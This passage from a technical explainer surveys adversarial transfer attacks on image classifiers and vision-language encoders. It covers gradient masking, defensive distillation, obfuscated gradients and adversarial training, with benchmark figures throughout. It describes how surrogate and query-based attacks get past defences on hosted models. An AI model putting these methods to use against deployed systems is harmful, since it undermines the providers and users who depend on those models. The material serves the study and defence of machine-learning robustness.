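| Errors under attack, 800 queries | 84.50% | 94.2% |
| Errors under attack, 6,400 queries | 97.17% | 100% |

The new model was slightly less accurate than the original on clean images and did worse under attack. The researchers report only one such model, so the differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the extra training data helped.

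Papernot and colleagues call this only an approximation of adversarial training. In the full method, the developer keeps making new adversarial examples from the current model throughout training. When the model learns to handle one set of examples, the next set targets the errors that remain. Google's API did not allow this because it accepted a finished data file and returned a finished model, so the researchers could only add a large number of ready-made examples to the data.

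Those examples came from a surrogate of the old Google model, so they exploited the old model's errors. The new model could classify them all correctly and still have other weaknesses. The second surrogate learned from the new model's labels, which let the attackers find weaknesses that the added examples had not covered.

Papernot and colleagues thought the defence most likely failed because Google was using a shallow model, perhaps one as simple as Amazon's. Such a model may be unable to resist adversarial examples however many it is trained on. But they could not check what Google was using, and the problem with ready-made examples could also explain the failure.

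So the 100% error rate is weak evidence of how well proper adversarial training would protect a hosted model. When the researchers applied the full method to their own network, it blocked nearly all transferred examples in the most favourable setting. Outsiders can no longer repeat the test on the original service, because Google shut down the Prediction API on April 30, 2018.

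## Why hiding a model's gradients does not stop transfer

A hosted model's gradients are already secret, but gradient masking makes them useless even to someone who has the model's parameters. Papernot and colleagues argued in 2016 that gradient masking does not stop transfer attacks, and tested the claim on defended models they trained on their own computers.

### Gradient masking and robustness

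A model is robust around an image if it gives the right answer for every version of that image within a given budget ε. A model with masked gradients still gives wrong answers for some of those versions, but an attacker who follows its gradient does not find them.

The target model in the earlier worked example gave a picture a score of 1.2 and classified it as a stop sign because the score was positive. Suppose the provider masks the model's gradient by replacing every positive score with 1 and every other score with 0. The model's classifications stay the same, but the new score is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and gives the fast gradient sign method no direction to step in. The transferred step with ε = 0.3 still works because it lowers the underlying score to −0.15, which changes the output from 1 to 0.

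Some ordinary models mask their gradients without any added defence. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each image the label of the most similar training image, so its output changes abruptly at the borders between classes and is constant elsewhere. Papernot and colleagues use it as an example of masking. Goodfellow and colleagues had already fooled such classifiers with adversarial examples made on a smoothed version.

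*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) points out that it can be hard to tell whether a defence has removed errors or only made them harder to find. Many defences remove some errors and make others harder to find.

### The argument and its premises

The case against masking as a defence rests on four premises:

1. An attacker needs a useful direction in which to change the image, but it does not have to come from the target's gradient.
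2. A surrogate can supply one.
3. The target's defence leaves the surrogate's gradients intact.
4. Directions that mislead the surrogate also mislead the target.

If all four hold, masking the gradients does not stop transfer. The stop-sign example shows that an attacker can find the direction of the perturbation without the target's gradient, and query-based attacks don't need that gradient either.

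A surrogate can supply an attack direction, but some surrogates supply poor ones. Demontis and colleagues describe a complex surrogate whose loss is so irregular that the attack gets stuck in a local optimum. The resulting example fails to fool even a classifier of the same type trained on different data. An example made on a simpler surrogate fools both simple and complex targets, which helps explain why smoother surrogates make better attacks. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) diagnoses gradient masking by attacking the defended model with directions from a surrogate whose gradients are not masked.

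Hiding the target's gradients cannot affect a surrogate that the attacker trained without contacting the target. It also has little effect on a surrogate trained on the defended model's labels, because a label gives only the top-scoring class, and masking gradients changes few of the labels. The surrogate therefore learns roughly the same borders between classes as it would from an undefended model, and it has ordinary gradients of its own. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, report that surrogates can defeat gradient-hiding defences even when the attacker knows nothing about the defence. However, they call their method "gray-box", so it may assume more access than a hosted model allows.

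The least certain premise is that the two models share harmful directions. Papernot and colleagues found more agreement between gradient signs on handwritten digits than chance would explain. Their test statistic was 596 for a pair of random sign patterns and between 61,403 and 88,813 for the real pairs. The relationship need not be strong, though, because with 10,000 images even a modest correlation gives a very large statistic. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found high gradient similarity between networks of different architectures when their training data matched, and transfer success followed a similar pattern.

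Comparing gradients also cannot show whether an attack will transfer to a masked target, because the target's own gradient is uninformative. The formula from Demontis and colleagues multiplies ε by the length of the target's gradient, so it predicts that a transfer attack does no damage to a target whose gradient is zero. That prediction is wrong for the masked stop-sign model, because the formula assumes that the loss keeps changing at the rate it has at the original image. A transfer attack succeeds if the surrogate's direction leads to a wrong answer somewhere within the budget, and only an attack on the defended model can test that.

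### How defensive distillation masks gradients

Defensive distillation works by changing the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns the class scores z into probabilities:

probability of class i = e^(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, describe the training in three steps:

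1. Train a network, the teacher, at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Record the teacher's probabilities for every training image, for example 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1.
3. Train a second network of the same size on those probabilities, at the same temperature.

The provider then sets the temperature back to 1 and uses the second network. During training the softmax divided every score by 100, so the network learned to produce scores about 100 times larger to compensate. At temperature 1 nothing shrinks them any more. With two classes, the effect on a typical gap between the scores is as follows:

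| | Gap between scores | Temperature | Probability of the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Distilled network in training | 500 | 100 | 0.7% |
| Distilled network in use | 500 | 1 | about e⁻⁵⁰⁰ |

With the usual loss, the gradient is proportional to the probability of the wrong class. For the distilled network in use, that probability is e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸. Neural networks commonly use 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent positive values much smaller than 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero, although 64-bit numbers could represent it.

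The gap of 500 is an illustration, but real scores grow by a similar factor. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of each image's class scores. The sum averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at temperature 100.

Defensive distillation looked very effective against the attacks of the time. At temperature 100, it cut the success rate of one targeted attack on handwritten digits, which changes a few pixels a lot, to 0.45%. Carlini and Wagner undid this mainly by dividing the scores by 100 again before computing the gradient. Their modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, though they warn that they tuned it for distilled networks.

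In a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the same two researchers measured how much an image has to change before a distilled network misclassifies it. With a stronger attack, the size of this change on handwritten digits had almost no correlation with the distillation temperature (−0.05). On CIFAR-10, the average change needed for targeted attacks rose from 0.33 to 0.60 with distillation, so the paper's conclusion that distillation adds almost no robustness is a little too strong. But the attack still succeeded every time, with changes too small to see.

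Rounding does not fully explain why distillation stops attacks. Dividing the scores by the temperature revives several attacks, but the paper reports that distillation still stops the fast gradient sign method after this correction, for unknown reasons.

### Transfer attacks on distilled networks

Papernot and colleagues distilled their own digit classifiers at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. They attacked each one with the fast gradient sign method, first using the classifier's own gradient and then using the gradient of a surrogate trained on its labels. Distillation blocked the direct attack, but the transferred examples succeeded at all three temperatures. Since the attack method was the same, the difference came from which model's gradient the attacker used.

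One explanation is that distillation shrinks the gradients only near the training images. The attacker's surrogate model has not been distilled, so it still has the gradients the attack needs.

Distillation may still make transfer somewhat harder. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* also tested transfer, using adversarial examples built with different values of κ, the margin by which the surrogate's score for the wrong class must exceed its score for every other class. Nearly all the examples transferred to an ordinary target once κ reached about 20, while a distilled target required a κ of 40. This is a modest obstacle, because raising κ requires a larger perturbation but no extra access to the target.

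### Robustness to tiny and to finite changes

Papernot and colleagues also tested adversarial training on a digit classifier of their own. Unlike in their attempt on Google's service, they could make new adversarial examples after every batch of training data. They trained one model with examples at ε = 0.15 and another at ε = 0.3, then attacked both at larger or equal budgets:

| Training ε | Attack ε | White-box attack | Transfer attack |
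|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

In every row, the examples fooled the surrogate more than 93% of the time, so badly made examples do not explain the low transfer rates in the last two rows.

For the model trained at 0.15, the transfer attack did much better than the white-box attack. Whether a model is robust or fragile, its own gradient should normally guide an attack better than a surrogate's, so this result suggests that training had distorted the gradient near each image while leaving errors further away. For the model trained at 0.3 and attacked at 0.4, the white-box attack succeeded nearly three times as often as the transfer attack, as expected.

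Papernot and colleagues distinguish infinitesimal changes to an image from finite ones. A gradient describes how the loss responds to an infinitesimal change. A defence can flatten the loss at that scale but leave it unchanged for larger changes, such as those in a transferred example. To stop transfer, the model has to give the right answer for every change within the perturbation budget. They therefore recommend defending against finite changes.

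The results fit this account, but ε = 0.15 is not tiny, since it lets each pixel change by 38 of the 255 steps between black and white. Both attacks on the model trained at 0.15 also went well beyond that budget, and the researchers report no attack at 0.15. Some of the model's errors may therefore come from training only on smaller perturbations than the attacks used. That would not explain why the transfer attack beat the white-box one, so masking is probably part of the explanation.

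The 1.31% figure comes from a single-step attack on handwritten digits, against a model trained on single-step examples. A stronger attack could have caused more errors.

Gradient masking does not always flatten the loss. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) plotted the loss around images for several networks and found that, in those with masked gradients, the loss rose sharply close to the image and then fell quickly. An attack that follows the gradient can get stuck on that nearby peak, even if the model would misclassify images farther away.

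### Obfuscated gradients

Distillation was soon out of favour, but masking was not. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against white-box attacks. Seven of the defences relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from the way a defence is built. They found three forms and a way around each:

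| Form | Why the gradient is useless | How to get a useful one |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | The defence includes a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding | Run the real step forwards, but use a smooth approximation to compute the gradient |
| Stochastic | The defence makes random choices, so each gradient reflects only one of them | Average over many random choices |
| Vanishing or exploding | A long chain of computations makes the gradient extremely small or large | Rewrite the problem so that the gradient need not pass through the chain |

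These methods completely defeated six of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients and partially defeated the seventh. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training.

One of the seven defences, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off some of the network's neurons each time it classifies an image. Its designers had tested it against an attack that took one gradient step, based on one random choice of neurons. When Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged ten gradients at each step, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

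These were white-box attacks, so they do not measure transfer. The evidence on thermometer encoding, another of the seven defences, covers both white-box and transfer attacks. This defence replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Small changes to a pixel usually leave its row unchanged, so the encoding has no useful derivative. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack. Adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained model reduced accuracy to 67%, and Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30% with their improved white-box attack. The transfer attack exposed the masked gradients, because it lowered accuracy more than the original white-box attack did. However, it caused fewer than half as many errors as the improved attack. Adversarial training without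 the encoding kept accuracy near 50%, so the encoding had made the model less robust.

When a transfer attack beats a white-box one, masking is the likely cause. Athalye and colleagues list four other warning signs:

- A single-step attack works better than an iterative one.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A much larger budget does not raise the success rate.
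- The attack fails on some images even with no limit on the perturbation.

A defence can pass all these checks and still rely on gradient masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as conclusive, although it does not cover every case. Athalye and colleagues had given the same warning themselves.

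A provider can also mask gradients by accident. *Guidance Through Surrogate* found masking in models trained with label smoothing, a common technique that trains a network to be slightly less than certain of the correct label. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) warns that unintentional masking can create a false impression of robustness. A company that tested such a model using only the model's own gradients could conclude that it was safe to deploy.

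### Nine defences against black-box attacks

A defence that masks its gradients may survive gradient-based attacks but still fail against an attacker who never uses those gradients. *Beware the Black-Box* warns that, unlike in most areas of security, adversarial machine learning results against a well-informed attacker do not carry over to a poorly informed one. The principle that they should carry over is sound, because an attacker with full access could always ignore the target's gradients and use a surrogate. But researchers often test "white-box robustness" with gradient-based attacks alone, which leaves out that option.

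Kaleel Mahmood and three colleagues tested this on nine defences published from 2018 onwards. They attacked each with six methods, at ε = 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. Some of their attackers trained a surrogate on the original data and labels without querying the defended model. Others used the defended model to label their training images, as in the 2016 attacks, so that the surrogate would resemble that model more closely.

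On each dataset, seven of the nine defences improved accuracy under the querying attack by less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network. The two exceptions on CIFAR-10 were Buffer Zones (BUZz) and a statistical test called The Odds Are Odd. On Fashion-MNIST, they were BUZz and a barrage of random image transformations (BaRT).

The nine defences work in different ways, so the overall result is not a direct test of masking. The best test among them is k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), which keeps only the largest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. This makes the output jump as the image changes, which masks the gradient. Its designers also said that it resisted transfer attacks better than ordinary networks. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an untargeted iterative attack, calculated from the differences that *Beware the Black-Box* reports:

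| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attacker makes no queries | Attacker queries with 1% of the training data | Attacker queries with all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 38.4% | 79.3% | 25.9% |
| k-WTA | 87.5% | 38.5% | 77.5% | 13.5% |
| The Odds Are Odd | 71.4% | 61.7% | 89.7% | 57.8% |
| BUZz-8 | 75.7% | 89.2% | 99.3% | 92.6% |

Gradient masking gave k-WTA essentially no protection from this attack. When the attacker could query the model and had all the training data, k-WTA did worse than an undefended model. The paper attributes this to k-WTA's slightly lower accuracy on clean images, but the gap between the two models is more than twice as large under attack. It also argues that changing how neurons respond should not add security if the network treats clean images almost exactly as before.

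Few attackers on a commercial service would have its whole training set. With 1% of the data, or 500 images, the attack was much weaker, but it was about equally weak against the undefended network. The shortage of data limited the attacker, and k-WTA added no further protection.

BUZz-8 and The Odds Are Odd did much better, though both lost much of their accuracy on clean images. Both can refuse to label an image that looks manipulated, and a refusal counts as a success for the defence when the image is adversarial, so BUZz-8 can score higher under attack than on clean images. Refusals also interfere with training the surrogate, because the attackers in this study discarded every image the target would not label. The paper leaves open whether an attacker could do better by also learning from the refusals.

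## Adversarial training against a model's own adversarial examples

Adversarial training tries to remove a model's errors instead of hiding them the way gradient masking does. The full method makes new adversarial examples throughout training. Papernot and colleagues could only approximate this on Google's service in 2016, but a provider that trains its own models can do it.

### The min-max problem

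Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss as small as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, add an attack to this problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label and δ a perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than ε. The inner maximum is the attack, which keeps the parameters fixed and looks for the most damaging perturbation. The outer minimum is the training. For each batch of images, the developer does the following:

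1. Search for the worst perturbation of each image, using the model's current parameters.
2. Compute the loss on the perturbed images with their correct labels.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower that loss.

The attack on the next batch then targets the updated model. If the worst perturbation within the budget leaves the loss small, no perturbation within that budget can fool the model on that image. This holds whichever model the perturbation came from, so it also covers transferred examples.

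In a linear model, the inner problem has an exact solution. In the earlier worked example, the target gave its picture a score of 1.2. The worst perturbation lowers that score by 5.5ε, where 5.5 is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. With ε = 0.3, the outer step uses a score of 1.2 − 1.65 = −0.45, which is a wrong answer even though the model classifies the clean picture correctly. Because larger weights make this drop larger, training tends to shrink any weight that helps an attacker more than it helps the model find the right answer.

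Neural networks have no such formula for the worst perturbation, so the developer has to search for a bad one and hope that no other is much worse. Mądry and colleagues searched with PGD, the iterative attack, starting from a random point within the budget. For CIFAR-10, they took seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether this search was reliable by running it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at very different perturbations, but the losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. The researchers concluded that other gradient-based attacks would be unlikely to do much better, although they could not rule out a rare perturbation that does far more damage.

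### Why one step is not enough

A seven-step search adds seven gradient computations to each training step, so a single-step search would take much less computation. But a model can lower its loss on single-step examples without learning to classify every image within the budget correctly. It can instead distort its loss so that the single step no longer finds the images it misclassifies, which is called gradient masking.

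Suppose that brightening part of an image by 4/255 causes an error but brightening it by 8/255 does not. A single step of 8/255 misses the error, so training never corrects it, but steps of 2/255 would find it.

Mądry and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they trained networks on single-step examples with a large ε. The networks overfitted to that narrow set of examples, did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD. With a small ε, the loss was often close enough to linear that one step found nearly the same examples as PGD. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) also describes single-step training as insufficient against PGD and calls PGD the preferred method for training robust models.

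However, multi-step training needs a larger network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although the same networks could learn the task normally without the attack.

### Transfer to a robust model

Mądry and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network with adversarial examples made from the network itself, a second network trained in the same way, and a copy with ordinary training. All the attacks used a perturbation budget of 8/255.

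| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD on an ordinary copy, 7 steps | 86.0% |
| PGD on a robust copy, 7 steps | 64.2% |
| White-box PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| White-box PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The white-box attacks lowered accuracy the most, as expected for a model whose gradients are not masked. The success of the transfer attacks depended heavily on the surrogate. Examples from the ordinary copy lowered accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, while those from the robust copy lowered it by 23.1, about 62% of the drop caused by the seven-step white-box attack.

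Adversarial training therefore seems to reduce transfer in both ways that the formula from Demontis and colleagues suggests, by making the model less sensitive and its gradients less like those of ordinary models. Mądry and colleagues found that transferred examples became less effective when they trained against a stronger attack or used a larger network. The correlation between the surrogate's and target's gradients also weakened as the networks grew. An attacker can recover some of the similarity between the gradients by using a robust surrogate, but the target remains less sensitive.

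### Thirteen attacks on ImageNet models

CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and attacks have improved since 2017. Djilani and colleagues ran a harder test with 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Nine were transfer attacks and four used queries, two of which combined them with surrogates. The budget was 4/255, and all the surrogates had ordinary training. The table shows some of the success rates on the two ResNet-50 targets:

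| Attack | How it works | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Accumulates gradients from earlier steps | 57.8% | 1.5% |
| DI-FGSM | Randomly resizes and pads the image at each step | 71.3% | 1.9% |
| LGV | Attacks many versions of one surrogate, collected during extra training | 90.1% | 1.3% |
| BASES | Attacks ten surrogates and uses queries to adjust their weights | 81.1% | 2.8% |
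| TREMBA | Trains a generator on surrogates, then refines its output with queries | 89.6% | 3.6% |

Square was the best attack on the defended model and succeeded on about 16% of images. It makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that help, so it needs queries but no surrogate. BASES and TREMBA both stayed below 6% even when given four times as much computation.

The paper's headline result, the fall from 87% to 2% mentioned earlier, is also for LGV (87.39% and 2.17%). That comparison is a little unfair, because the undefended target was a ResNet-50 and the defended one a smaller ResNet-18. When both targets are ResNet-50s, the drop is just as large, from 90.1% to 1.3% (or 2.9%, according to another table in the same paper).

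Djilani and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can be a highly effective baseline defence for systems behind an API. Their result is strong evidence that a provider could use this defence to stop most small-perturbation attacks crafted on ordinary public models, though they did not test any hosted service.

### When white-box robustness predicts transfer

Djilani and colleagues then attacked nine defended models from RobustBench. They compared the success rates of the black-box attacks with those of AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that RobustBench uses to rank models.

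| Target | Defence | AutoAttack | LGV | BASES | TREMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard adversarial training | 50.5% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | Standard adversarial training | 42.9% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| Swin-B | Adversarial training with heavy data augmentation and pretraining | 27.1% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Swin-L | Same as Swin-B | 26.0% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
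| ConvNeXtV2 + Swin-L | Combination of a robust and an ordinary model | 25.5% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 2.9% |

Models that did better against AutoAttack generally also did better against black-box attacks, so the researchers suggest that white-box robustness can serve as a proxy for black-box robustness. But the relationship is loose and mostly reflects the gap between standard adversarial training and the improved version. Among models with the same defence, larger ones resisted AutoAttack better but often did no better against transferred examples.

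The combined model is an exception. Of the nine models, AutoAttack succeeded least often against this one, but BASES succeeded more often against it than against the simplest defended models. Djilani and colleagues suspect that its ordinary half makes it vulnerable to examples from ordinary surrogates.

These findings seem to contradict *Beware the Black-Box*, which warned that white-box results do not carry over to black-box attacks. The two probably disagree because they used different defences and tests. Gradient-based attacks alone can miss the errors of a model whose gradients are masked.

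All nine models in the newer study used some adversarial training, and AutoAttack includes Square, which does not use gradients, so gradient masking is less likely to make it fail. A white-box score is therefore useful for predicting transfer if the white-box attack was strong enough, but it cannot replace a transfer test, as the results for the combined model show.

### Robust surrogates

Djilani and colleagues repeated their attacks with surrogates that also had adversarial training, again at 4/255. Each cell gives the success rate with ordinary surrogates and then with robust ones:

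| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-18 | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.6% → 16.0% | 1.0% → 12.4% | 0.5% → 8.9% |
| LGV | 87.4% → 81.3% | 2.2% → 2.8% | 1.1% → 1.6% |
| BASES | 81.1% → 17.9% | 2.4% → 12.0% | 1.3% → 12.6% |

Robust surrogates raised success rates against defended models by an average of 6.49 percentage points, according to the paper's introduction (6.42 in its results section). Most of these rates had been near zero, so the increase was large relative to where they started. BASES's success rate on Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, almost half of AutoAttack's rate on the same model.

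BASES had two advantages in that test. It used the target's outputs to adjust its attack, and its surrogates included a Swin-B that the target's developers had trained with the same kind of defence. But MI-FGSM's success rate still rose from 0.5% to 8.9%, even though it made no queries and used an unrelated convolutional surrogate.

LGV barely improved, because the extra training it gives its surrogates destroyed their robustness. Ten surrogates collected during this training classified no images correctly under AutoAttack. Another attack made ten variants of the same robust network without further training, and these averaged 51.5% accuracy in the same test.

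The gradients help explain these results. Across 1,000 images, the gradients of robust targets aligned better with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary surrogates, even when the architectures were very different. This fits the finding in *Shared Vulnerabilities* that robust models share weaknesses.

An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is robust could make one image on a robust surrogate and another on an ordinary one, then send both. The choice of surrogate matters because robust surrogates lowered success against the ordinary ResNet-50 by an average of 35 percentage points. It may matter less with larger perturbations, since *Shared Vulnerabilities* found that a robust transformer was an excellent surrogate for ordinary models at 16/255.

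### Larger perturbations

Adversarial training prepares a model for perturbations up to a chosen size, but a real attacker may exceed that limit. In tests by Mądry and colleagues, accuracy on handwritten digits dropped sharply once perturbations slightly exceeded 0.3, the limit used in training.

The ImageNet models in Djilani and colleagues' tests weakened more gradually. These are the success rates with ordinary surrogates:

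| Target and attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50, LGV | 1.3% | 5.3% | 15.2% |
| Robust ResNet-50, TREMBA | 3.6% | 9.5% | 32.7% |
| Robust Swin-L, LGV | 1.0% | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Robust Swin-L, TREMBA | 1.3% | 4.0% | 16.4% |

The pure transfer attack failed on most images even at 16/255, so the protection extends some way beyond 4/255, at least when the attacker uses ordinary surrogates.

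Wang and colleagues report less reassuring results at 16/255. Their benchmark includes a network from 2020 that was adversarially trained with a fast, single-step method. Most of the reported success rates against it are between 40% and 50%, but these include mistakes the network would have made without an attack. The weakest attack scored 38.4%, which is probably close to the network's error rate on clean images.

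The network misclassified 70.8% of images under the strongest attack, the distribution relevant attack, which fine-tunes the surrogate to bring its gradients closer to those of the underlying data distribution. If the network already misclassified about 38% of images, this attack reversed roughly half of its correct answers. OPS produced a chosen wrong label for 45.2% of images, while the other targeted attacks that transform the input managed at most 0.2%. These figures show that results from older attacks can make a defence look safer than it is. They do not show how a multi-step defence would perform, because a single-step one may be unusually weak.

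### The cost in accuracy

In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the network got 95.2% of clean images right with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The error rate rose from 4.8% to 12.7%, so customers who never face an attack would see more than twice as many mistakes. One reason for the loss is that adversarial training makes a model rely less on non-robust features, which help it classify ordinary images.

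Outsiders often cite this loss to explain why providers might avoid adversarial training. Providers do not appear to have said publicly whether they use it on hosted image models, or why not, so this explanation is only a plausible guess. The extra computation may also matter, and *FPT-Noise* (2025) lists extensive retraining among the drawbacks. PubDef is meant to keep more clean accuracy by training against attacks generated on other models.

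Djilani and colleagues say that adversarial training no longer lowers the clean accuracy of very large models trained with extensive data augmentation, and may even raise it. They cite other research for this and do not test it themselves. If they are right, the usual objection to adversarial training is out of date for some classifiers, but recent results on vision encoders still show a clear loss of clean accuracy.

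### Robust encoders for models that read images

Many language models that accept pictures use a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into an embedding, which is a list of numbers representing the image's content. The encoder often comes from CLIP, a model trained to give matching images and captions similar embeddings. CLIP can also classify an image by finding the class description whose embedding is closest to the image's. A provider could make the vision encoder robust without retraining the language model.

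There are two main ways to do this:

- **TeCoA** fine-tunes the encoder on labelled images. The inner search looks for a perturbation that makes the image match the wrong class description, and the outer step restores the correct match.
- **FARE** uses no labels. The inner search looks for the perturbation that moves the image's embedding farthest from the one the original encoder gave the clean image, and the outer step pulls it back.

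In symbols, FARE minimises the largest value of

‖ original encoder(x) − new encoder(x + δ) ‖²

for perturbations δ within the budget. Because the new embeddings stay close to the old ones, a language model that worked with the original encoder should still understand them. TeCoA only tries to preserve the match with the class descriptions in its training data. Its first version used a two-step search and a budget of just 1/255, but according to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), later researchers got better results with ten steps and other changes to the training.

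Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, compared the two methods with CARE, their own combination of them. All the encoders learned from ImageNet, and the table gives average accuracy on 13 other datasets under white-box attacks:

| Encoder | Training ε | Clean images | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
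| Original CLIP | None | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |
| CARE | 4/255 | 62.2% | 47.7% | 34.5% |

FARE kept more clean accuracy than TeCoA, but every robust encoder lost at least six percentage points of it. Training at 4/255 protected better against the larger attack but reduced clean accuracy more. The FARE encoder trained at 2/255 lost more than half of its remaining accuracy when the attack budget doubled.

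FARE trained at 2/255 is 6.1 points less accurate on clean images and 43.1 points more accurate under an attack of that size. If all errors are equally bad, it improves average accuracy only when more than about 12% of incoming images are adversarial. Most services probably see far fewer, so a provider might hesitate to use it. For some uses, though, one successful attack could do much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

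Nguyen and colleagues also put the encoders into LLaVA, an open language model that accepts images, and left the rest of the model unchanged. An attack at 2/255 cut the original model's captioning score on one standard dataset from 115.5 to 4.0. With FARE trained at 2/255, the score was 109.9 on clean images and 53.6 under attack.

*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes FARE's effect on clean performance in such models as minimal. That is fair for captioning, but accuracy on questions about text in images fell from 37.1% to 31.9%, a loss of about one correct answer in seven.

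These results come from white-box attacks. If those attacks were strong, a transfer attack should do no more damage. But white-box tests do not measure how much better the encoders would do against a realistic transfer attack, and Djilani and colleagues did not test CLIP.

Robust encoders can also help attackers. *VEAttack* (2025) made adversarial images on CLIP's ordinary encoder and on a robust FARE encoder, then tested them on other models that match images and text. On the task of finding the right caption for an image, using the FARE encoder instead of the ordinary one raised the attack's score from 16.58 to 35.35 against ALBEF and from 44.06 to 55.17 against a convolutional version of CLIP.

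Both targets were ordinary models, so this is the opposite of what Djilani and colleagues found with robust surrogates. The difference may be because FARE only fine-tunes an existing encoder, which could leave it closer to ordinary models than a heavily defended classifier is. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* likewise found that mild adversarial training can produce better surrogates.

Transfer attacks on such models are still improving. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) beat the previous best attack by 8 to 15 percentage points on a standard image-and-caption task, partly by removing a stage that they thought overfitted to the surrogate. Their attack changes both the image and the text, so an attacker who controls only the image might not get the same benefit.

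## Training against attacks made on other models

Ordinary adversarial training generates its examples using the model being trained. A provider mainly concerned about transfer attacks can instead generate them using other trained models whose weights stay fixed. These source models play the same role as an attacker's surrogates, so the training examples resemble those the attacker will send.

Fixed source models also prevent the gradient masking that spoils single-step training. The provider now minimises

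average of loss(θ, x + δₛ, y)

where δₛ is a perturbation made on source model S. It does not depend on the parameters θ, so the model cannot weaken the example by masking its gradient and has to classify it correctly. The drawback is narrower coverage. The min-max method searches the whole perturbation budget for the worst case, but this one prepares a model only for the kinds of perturbation its source models produce.

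### Ensemble adversarial training

Ensemble adversarial training, introduced in 2017, mixes the two kinds of example. The "ensemble" is the group of models that supply the examples, and the finished defence is a single network. Its developers trained ImageNet networks as follows:

1. Take two or three networks that have already had ordinary training, and freeze them.
2. For each batch of images, pick at random either one of these networks or the network being trained.
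3. Replace half the batch with adversarial examples, made with a single gradient step on the chosen network.
4. Train on the mixed batch with the correct labels.

To test the result, they held three other ordinary networks out of training. They ran five attack methods on each and on all three together, which gave 20 transfer attacks with a budget of 16/256. The table shows error rates, with the worst of the 20 attacks in the fourth column:

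| Network | Training | Clean images | Worst transfer attack | One-step white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Inception v3 | Adversarial, single-step | 22.0% | 40.8% | 26.6% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, 2 source models | 23.6% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, 3 source models | 24.2% | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6% | 44.4% | 50.7% |
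| Inception-ResNet v2 | Adversarial, single-step | 19.8% | 34.5% | 21.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Ensemble, 2 source models | 20.2% | 27.0% | 26.0% |

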